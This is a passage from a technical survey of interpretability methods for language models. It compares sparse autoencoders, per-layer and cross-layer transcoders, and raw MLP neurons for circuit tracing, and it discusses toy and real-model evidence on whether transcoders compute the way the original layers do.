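SAEs can also be used to build circuits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia 70M. They kept the original model intact and treated each SAE's latents and reconstruction error as parts of the model's computation. To find which of these parts matter, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated how the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if one latent took its value from the other prompt.

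Testing every latent separately would be slow, so they estimated the effects from slopes. For better accuracy, they averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes $x_1^2$, averaging between 0 and 3 gives close to the correct 9 instead of 18. The links between nodes still hold only for the inputs used to estimate them.

To score a circuit, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every node averaged. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while explaining half took around 1,500 neurons. The nodes included SAE errors, though, and one error node can hold far more information than one neuron.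 Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. To have few enough nodes to label by hand, they used a smaller circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", with 86 nodes and a score of 0.21.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the readable part of such a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder. Transcoder graphs have the same weakness. A replacement score of 0.37 means that 63% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

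### Removing a spurious cue

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits for a practical task. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia 70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender. Using their method, SHIFT, they found the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, judged by hand whether each of its 67 latents was relevant to the task, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant. They needed no examples of male nurses or female professors.

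The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck (sees only similarity to listed concepts) | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
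| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is some of the best evidence that a circuit made of dictionary latents can be useful. SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, and choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with a ranking based on labels that SHIFT didn't use. The team gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because the neurons were too hard to interpret. But the test used a very small model and one dataset with an obvious spurious cue, and a less familiar cue could be much harder for a person to recognise.

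Transcoders' higher explanation scores might make the judging step easier. But removal might be harder, because the SAEs in this experiment covered the attention outputs and the residual stream, which MLP transcoders don't.

### SAE and transcoder circuits compared

Researchers prefer transcoders for circuit work largely because of the algebra of the links between features. Mazur and colleagues, for example, chose transcoders for this reason after finding that transcoders reconstructed no worse than SAEs.

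The main circuit studies each used either transcoders or SAEs, not both. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder circuits with neurons, Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders and neurons, and Marks and colleagues compared SAE circuits with neurons. Their scores can't be compared either, because a faithfulness score measures how well the model performs when everything outside the circuit is replaced by its average value, while a replacement score measures how much of the influence in a graph traces back to the prompt, without removing anything.

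*Sparse Transformer* provides a model on which a direct comparison could be checked against something close to a right answer, because small groups of its neurons account for individual predictions. On "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, with a median of 12. The transcoder recovered single neurons better at one layer, which should help in tracing such circuits, but small errors in individual latents can add up over several layers, as they did in the perturbation checks on the 18-layer model.

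## Whether a transcoder computes the way the layer does

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs on ordinary text and still compute them by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, where many algorithms give the same result. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the transcoder uses the same steps as the layer.

An SAE describes what an activation vector contains, so the question of whether it computes the way the layer does hardly arises. Its description is valid if its latents are readable and add up to the vector. A transcoder also implies an explanation of how the layer turns its input into its output, and that explanation can be wrong even when every output is right. Olah admits that he underestimated how big a change this was when researchers began tracing circuits with transcoders in 2024.

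### Why interventions need the right mechanism

Suppose a layer writes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)\,v$, and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ on all ordinary text. A transcoder with one latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and writes $v$ has zero error on that text. If a researcher removes $x_2$ from the stream, the transcoder's output drops to zero, but the layer's output doesn't change. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show $x_2$ as the cause instead of $x_1$, and measuring reconstruction on more ordinary text would not reveal the mistake.

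Interventions break correlations that hold in ordinary text, so a transcoder used in them has to respond to changes as the layer does. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that perturbing the replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original. In the perturbation checks on the 18-layer model, the agreement between the two effects got much worse over several layers.

A single-layer transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the real layer's because, as Olah points out, it has to produce the layer's output after just one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But one step still leaves some room for a different mechanism.

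### Memorising a repeated input

Olah shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU units per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the two units per coordinate that the layer uses.

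Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, all equal to $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional latent that fires on $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b).$$

The latents for the first three coordinates also changed direction, so they no longer fired on $p$. The real layer processes $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something the layer had not.

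The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the correct solution needs three active latents on $p$, while the memorising solution needs only one. Memorising therefore saves two active latents on 5% of inputs, or 0.1 per input on average. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether memorising latents formed. A strong penalty can therefore cause memorisation even of inputs that are repeated less often.

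This example uses $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ to show what goes wrong in an intervention. The table gives the first three coordinates and leaves out the other latents.

| Input | Real layer | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The latent matches the layer's output exactly at $p$. But if a researcher halves the first coordinate, the latent's contribution to all three outputs halves, although the real layer treats the coordinates independently. The other latents may activate and correct part of the error, but they were trained to be inactive near $p$.

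A latent like this would do well on most of the tests in earlier sections. It lowers both L0 and reconstruction error, and a description such as "fires on this passage" would predict its activity almost perfectly. Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. The language model may well have memorised some of them, in which case a dedicated latent would be faithful. We can't tell from where the latent fires whether the language model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

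### Training on slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the layer's local map, also called its Jacobian. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three coordinates are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output of the real layer depends only on its own coordinate. With the memorising latent, each output depends on all three. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

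$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Here the two matrices differ by 1 in six entries, so the penalty is 6, while the correct three-latent solution has a penalty of 0. Calculating both matrices in full for every token would take far too much compute in a real model. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and penalises $\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2$, which takes little compute and is proportional to the full penalty on average.

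In the toy model this removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three affected coordinates were still slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also satisfy the new penalty without using the layer's mechanism. A latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has an activation of 0.01 at $x = 1$, but a slope of 100. Latents with large weights and very negative biases can therefore correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or to an L1 penalty. Olah saw transcoders do this. A penalty closer to counting active latents reduced the benefit of doing so, because it penalizes a barely active latent nearly as much as a strongly active one.

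A perfect match between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer is not necessarily desirable. Suppose one feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for it and nine small ones that are by-products of sharing neurons. A good transcoder should leave those nine out. This makes it hard to interpret mismatches on real models, such as the cosine similarity of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured between the Jacobians of a Gemma 3 4B layer and its transcoder. Olah describes his work as preliminary and reports no test of Jacobian matching on a language model.

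### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

The one-step limit doesn't apply to CLTs, whose latents can write directly to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show that a CLT can turn a two-step computation into a single step. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

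where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer then computes the answer, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

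Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on the 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents per input, but none of those latents were in the second layer. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one pair was equal, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. Transcoders trained separately for each layer also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer latents read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

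The difference matters when someone edits the stream between the layers. With $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, $e$, $g$ and the answer are all 1. If a researcher deletes $e$, the real second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. In the CLT, the answer stays at 1 because the first layer has already written it.

The training loss rewards this shortcut. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so an active latent can write to more layers without any added penalty. Other CLTs penalize the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Nine decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of only 3, whereas nine separate latents with one such vector each would have a total of 9. This smaller penalty is useful when several layers strengthen the same feature, which is what CLTs are meant to capture, but it applies equally when a later layer turns the earlier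 result into something new. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's decoder separately, or letting latents write only to the next few layers.

The shortcut is unusually easy in the toy problem because a table for 16 possible inputs is short. With 20 binary variables, the table could need over a million entries, and a CLT might then have to keep the intermediate steps.

Testing the CLT on inputs outside the original 16 could also expose the lookup table. If $b$ is −0.5 instead of −1 in the example above, the real network gives $e = 0.5$ and an answer of 0.5, but nothing in the CLT's training pushes it towards that value. Lange thinks a similar test might work on real language models, but argues that faithfulness requires more than correct behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly in different ways, one by repeated addition and the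 other by the method taught in school.

On the opposing view, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. The two views are closer when it comes to interventions. Two methods of multiplication may agree on every input, but changing a partial result halfway through would affect them differently. An edit in the middle of a network also gives the later layers an unfamiliar input.

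### Different stories about the same model

Lange and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in real language models. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and the rest of the set-up as similar as possible. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

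In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the most likely next token came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contributions built up steadily with depth. Different groups trained these dictionaries, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast. One would also expect the CLT's contributions to be concentrated in early layers if it were correctly merging features that persist across layers.

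The most concrete case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, one group of latents promoted forms of "sell", and another promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Their graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised knowledge of the licence. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had no counterpart to the verb latents. Its "sell" latents connected mainly to latents in the first two layers that recognised individual tokens or fired on everything, which suggests that the model relies purely on memorising the licence.

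Lange and colleagues found some support for the per-layer account. The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This shows that the latents' directions can control the verb's form, but it doesn't prove that the model normally relies on them for the memorised licence. Adding a direction late in the network can change the output whether or not the model would have used it, so the CLT's account could still be right.

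Shabalin and Piotrowski report further preliminary evidence that CLTs may not compute the way the model's layers do. In two public CLTs, the more a latent used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). Together with the toy result, this is a good reason to check a CLT's short paths by intervening between the layers they skip. It may also explain why the CLT graph in the Copenhagen example lacked the steps by which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other.

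### A language model with known units

These failures don't show that transcoders are worse than SAEs at finding a layer's real units. The best evidence on this question comes from *Sparse Transformer*, in which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model whose units are known in advance. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and sets all but the eight most active to zero on each token.

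This constraint made the neurons much easier to explain. Their average explanation score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. An ordinary model with as many neurons scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width.

The earlier comparison of transcoders and SAEs used the middle layer. Korznikov and colleagues repeated it with other sparsity levels and two other designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token, and Matryoshka is the nested design described earlier. The table gives averages over three random seeds, and the cosine is between each neuron's output vector and the closest decoder vector.

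| Setting | Cosine: transcoder / SAE | Error: transcoder / SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 / 0.464 | 0.009 / 0.036 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 / 0.378 | 0.024 / 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 / 0.469 | 0.007 / 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 / 0.411 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 / 0.365 | 0.036 / 0.053 |

The transcoder leads in every row, although only in the top one does it have exactly the same form as the layer.

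The test still favours transcoders in a less obvious way. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the layer also suits an SAE, because every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set. But the SAE has to identify those eight from their sum in a single linear step. If the 8,192 vectors pointed in random directions and all active neurons were equally strong, the other seven would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to each latent's reading. The largest false reading among the silent neurons would typically be around 0.6 of a true one, so the SAE could easily miss weakly active neurons. The transcoder avoids this problem because it can detect the same input patterns as the neurons. An ordinary MLP layer may not have a sparse set of input patterns, because many neurons are active at once and most current models use gating.

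Even under these favourable conditions, the transcoder recovered the units only partly. A cosine of 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees, is far better than chance, since the closest of 8,192 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.24. But it is surprisingly low for a transcoder that reproduces 99% of the layer's output. This may be because reconstruction error depends mostly on frequently active neurons, while the cosine counts every neuron equally. The transcoder may have found the frequently active neurons and missed many of the rarely active ones.

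The transcoder did worse at recovering the neurons' input vectors, the patterns that make them fire. The average cosine between these vectors and the closest encoder vectors was 0.564, an angle of about 56 degrees. Input vectors matter at least as much as output vectors for interventions, because the encoder determines which upstream edits affect a latent. The loss also only weakly penalizes small errors in these vectors. If two input directions nearly always vary together, an encoder can read either one, as in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$.

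In the same project, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with a normalised error of 0.078. Each of its neurons mixed together about 150 of the original ones. Training a transcoder on this dense layer could provide a harder test. It would show whether the transcoder can recover the sparse units after compression, which is closer to what researchers hope transcoders do in real models. Korznikov and colleagues don't report that experiment.

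### What a skip connection changes

Paulo and colleagues added the skip connection to relax the limit on rank, which should help a transcoder match the layer's Jacobian. McDougall and colleagues go further and call the skip path "more faithful" for features that a layer only passes on or rotates. This is right if the layer applies a fixed linear map, because the latents that a plain transcoder uses to imitate the map don't correspond to separate steps in the layer.

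But the skip path can also absorb computation that isn't linear in the real layer. For any number $z$,

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = z + \text{ReLU}(-z).$$

If a ReLU neuron is active on 90% of tokens, a plain transcoder needs a latent that is also active on 90% of them. A skip transcoder can put the neuron's pre-activation $z$ in the skip path and use a latent that fires only on the other 10%, when the neuron is inactive. The output is the same and L0 is lower, so the loss favours this version. For a neuron that is active on only 1% of tokens, the same change would raise L0, so the loss wouldn't favour it. The skip path is therefore most likely to hide neurons that are active most of the time.

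The same thing can happen in Olah's absolute-value problem. As shown earlier, a skip transcoder can compute $|x_i|$ with a single latent that fires only when $x_i$ is negative. It therefore needs no active latents on the repeated input $p$, so memorising $p$ no longer helps. The skip path would remove one kind of unfaithfulness but introduce another.

Jacobian matching can't detect this substitution. When $x_i$ is negative, the skip path has a slope of 1 and the latent has a slope of −2, which add up to the correct −1. The transcoder also correctly predicts the effect of any change to the layer's input. It goes wrong only when someone edits the latents, as in the earlier example where switching off a latent left $-3v$ instead of zero. A skip transcoder can therefore be reliable for tracing the effects of upstream edits through a layer but misleading about which parts of the layer produce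 those effects.

None of these studies tests whether trained skip transcoders do this. Shabalin and Piotrowski's formula for a transcoder's Jacobian includes only the active latents, not $W_{\text{skip}}$, and *Sparse Transformer* tests only plain transcoders.

A small change to the Sparse Transformer experiment would provide a direct test. Researchers could add a known linear map to the sparse layer's output, train transcoders with and without a skip path, and check whether $W_{\text{skip}}$ recovers the map while the latents recover the neurons. They would also need to include neurons that are active on most tokens, since a skip path is most likely to absorb those. For real models, researchers could more simply compare how well each version of the paired transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* predicts the layer's response to an edited input.

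## Raw neurons as a rival to transcoders

An MLP layer's own neurons, which served as a baseline for probing, form a ready-made dictionary with no reconstruction error. Researchers train transcoders instead because single neurons are often polysemantic and too many are active at once. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that both problems are smaller than they seemed and that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons.

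### Turning neurons into a sparse dictionary

In a gated layer, neuron $i$ multiplies two projections of the input:

$$a_i = \phi(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x.$$

When $g_i$ is large and positive, $\phi(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so the neuron's slope is roughly $u_i\,w_{\text{gate}} + g_i\,w_{\text{up}}$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, this slope points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when it is negative. For example, with $w_{\text{up}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{gate}} = (0, 1)$, the neuron's activation is about 4 at $x = (2, 2)$ and about −4 at $x = (-2, 2)$, although the inputs are orthogonal.

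Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, as in their probing tests, because a neuron whose two halves each have a clear meaning would otherwise look polysemantic. For each token, they keep the $k$ units with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. They recommend a $k$ of about 64. A fixed activation threshold would work badly in Qwen 3 because activations grow about tenfold from early to late layers.

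The result is a narrow transcoder that needs no training. In Gemma 3 4B it has 20,480 units per layer, compared with 262,144 latents in a wide transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues had already found thresholded neurons worse than transcoders, but they observed that neurons become more interpretable at higher activations and can replace transcoders in attribution graphs.

When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, they retained 16% of the output variance, while the transcoder explained 64%.

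### Circuits made of neurons

In the circuit study by Marks and colleagues, neurons looked like a poor basis because it took around 1,500 of them to explain half of a small model's performance on subject–verb agreement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons should have used the activations inside the MLP as neurons, instead of the coordinates of its output vector, which have no special status. On the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the inner activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates.

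Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimate each neuron's effect. Their method, RelP, freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the curved part of the gate at their values on the prompt. A gated neuron then becomes a product of two linear functions. Multiplying activation by slope gives twice the output of such a product, so RelP halves the slope. This doubling is why the neuron computing $x_1^2$ in the earlier example received 18 instead of 9.

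With this method, about 200 nodes (each a neuron at one token position) preserved nearly all of the model's performance when every other node was set to its average value. Setting only those 200 to their average values removed nearly all of it. These circuits performed about as well as circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs, which could also include the SAE's error as a node. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

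They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, steering a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

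These results remove one reason for training a dictionary before tracing circuits. They don't show that neurons beat transcoders, because the comparison was with SAEs. A circuit of 257 neurons is also too large for a person to read without the kind of selection the team did by hand.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used neuron graphs to find 41 neurons in Gemma 3 27B linked to apologies and distress, then multiplied those neurons' output weights by −4. The share of conversations in which a judge rated the model's distress at 5 out of 10 or higher fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. They don't expect the edit to work better than removing a single direction from the weights, and they didn't try it with transcoder latents.

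### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the same layers. (Shabalin also co-wrote the paper that introduced skip transcoders.) They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with one of a neuron's two input directions and its decoder passes the same threshold with that neuron's output direction. Both thresholds are far above chance, since two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

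The table covers *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders with 262,144 latents. The columns for a cosine of 0.6 describe one layer two-thirds of the way through each model, and the columns for 0.7 average over the second half of the layers. The last column gives the calculated share of the dictionary that neuron features would take up if every neuron had exactly one latent for each sign.

| Gemma 3 model | Latents, 0.6 | Activations, 0.6 | Latents, 0.7 | Activations, 0.7 | One latent per signed neuron |
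|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% | 5.3% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% | 7.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% | 11.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% | 16.4% |

In late layers, neuron features make up a small part of each dictionary but about half or more of its activations, because they fire over ten times as often as other latents. In the first half of the layers, they account for only 12% to 27% of activations. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size mainly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. At a cosine of 0.7, there is close to one such latent per signed neuron throughout. Their share of activations rises steadily with model size only in the 0.6 column, so there is only weak evidence that transcoders for larger models rely more on neuron features.

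A skip path doesn't prevent this copying. In a skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, neuron features made up 11.7% of the latents and 54.8% of the activations.

Ye and colleagues emphasised the opposite result. Halfway through Gemma 2 2B, only 3.2% of transcoder latents had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any neuron's output direction, while 66% had no match above 0.3. The two findings are compatible because this count weights all latents equally, however rarely they fire, and uses a stricter threshold at an earlier layer. Ye and colleagues suggest that the unmatched latents may have come from the transcoder splitting neurons into simpler parts or learning features that the layer doesn't have.

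### Comparing local maps

If the unmatched latents describe real steps in the layer, they should help predict how its output changes when its input changes slightly. The layer's Jacobian (its local map) gives that response. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents, so researchers can calculate it for any subset of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

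$$\frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}.$$

In Olah's example of a memorising latent, the layer's Jacobian was the identity matrix and the latent's was all ones. Their cosine similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3}\cdot 3) \approx 0.58$.

The whole transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had the cosine of about 0.3 mentioned earlier. The neuron features alone scored nearly the same, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. Late layers in the 12B and 27B models showed the same pattern, and an equal number of the layer's own top neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

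A good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly, so a score of 0.3 doesn't prove that a transcoder is unfaithful. In Olah's example, a feature is spread over ten neurons. If the ten share the feature equally and their input and output directions are all at right angles, a single latent that correctly summarises them would score only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. Keeping all ten neurons would score 1, so the test favours neurons.

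But this bias doesn't explain why the other latents score so much lower than neuron features. In the same example, a latent that copied one of the ten neurons would also score 0.32, so a clean combination of neurons should do as well as a copy of one. The other latents' low score is therefore evidence against them, though only for small changes to the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions this way.

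### Which latents return in a second training run

A latent that reflects the layer's structure should also reappear after retraining the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with $k = 64$ on the same Gemma 3 4B layer. They called a latent stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

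| Width | Stable latents | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features were stable, compared with about 3% of the other latents at a width of 256,000. Quadrupling the width to a million added only 1,600 stable latents, bringing their total close to the number of signed neurons in the layer (20,480).

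Part of the instability comes from latents that hardly train. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 latents, many of the latents that weren't neuron features kept much of their random initialization. Their encoders had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values, while the encoders of neuron features had almost no similarity to theirs.

By contrast, JumpReLU transcoders of the same width had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 stable latents, so at least 54,000 latents reappeared in the second run without matching any single neuron. Most of the latents that still fired had also moved well away from their starting values. The claim that transcoders reliably learn little besides neurons therefore holds only for the TopK transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other stable latents represent. Since the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also use JumpReLU, these latents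 deserve study before anyone dismisses them as artefacts.

### Removing addition from a model

A well-understood circuit gives a more direct test of which latents matter. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal sum from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month.

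They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Groups of these neurons track the sum in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. A cycle of length 2, for example, separates odd sums from even ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that write to the same small subspace as these neurons. They found 87 in a public transcoder with 131,072 latents, and 63 of those had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to a neuron. They then subtracted the latents' contributions from the layer's real output.

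| Removed from layer 18 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| 63 latents that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

The transcoder has found most of the circuit, and removing its latents does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 less aligned latents are artefacts, because removing only those had no noticeable effect. But removing them along with the other 63 lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. The two groups may compensate for each other, so that the model can do without the 24 only while the 63 remain. The large drop therefore can't be attributed to neuron features alone.

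### Better reconstruction with worse predictions

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP layers with pruned neurons or transcoders and compared the resulting predictions with the original model's. For this they used KL divergence. If the original model gives token $t$ a probability of $p_t$ and the replacement gives it $q_t$, then

$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the replacement gives each 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.19.

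Pruned neurons at first had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B, but they did much better once Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output. With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders across the models tested, but a higher FVU. The skip path mentioned earlier reduced only the FVU.

The comparison is uneven because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence itself, while ordinary transcoders are trained only to reconstruct. A transcoder might improve just as much if its output passed through the same kind of map, trained the same way. The correction is also a dense matrix the same size as $W_{\text{skip}}$, so the corrected neurons are no longer simply the model's own units.

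They trained variants of their TopK transcoder without any KL term, which allow a fairer comparison. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B with $k = 32$.

| Transcoder | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting encoders | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Encoders start at neuron directions | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Each latent can fire only if its assigned neuron is among the most active | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| Extra loss pulls latents towards combinations of four neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 |

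The standard transcoder reconstructs best, but two of the variants match the model's predictions more closely. The differences are small, and the last variant does worse on both measures, so being closer to neurons doesn't always help. Still, ranking the four by FVU would give the wrong order for choosing a replacement model.

Low error also doesn't prove that a replacement layer uses the same mechanism as the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP to imitate another layer of Gemma 3 4B, with the same architecture and number of neurons. Its FVU was only 0.023, but 27% of the original neurons had no match above 0.7 in the new layer.

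Squared error is therefore a poor final target for a dictionary. For skip transcoders, the increases in loss that Paulo and colleagues measured are better evidence than the variance explained. These loss measurements also favoured the skip transcoder, but they came from replacing one layer at a time, and errors can build up when every layer is replaced at once.

Transcoders can still give more complete attribution graphs than raw neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, meaning that less of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Their own TopK transcoders didn't have this advantage. Keeping every neuron would raise the score to 1, but the graph would be far too large to read.

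### Which units are easier to understand

Neurons are easiest to interpret when they fire strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

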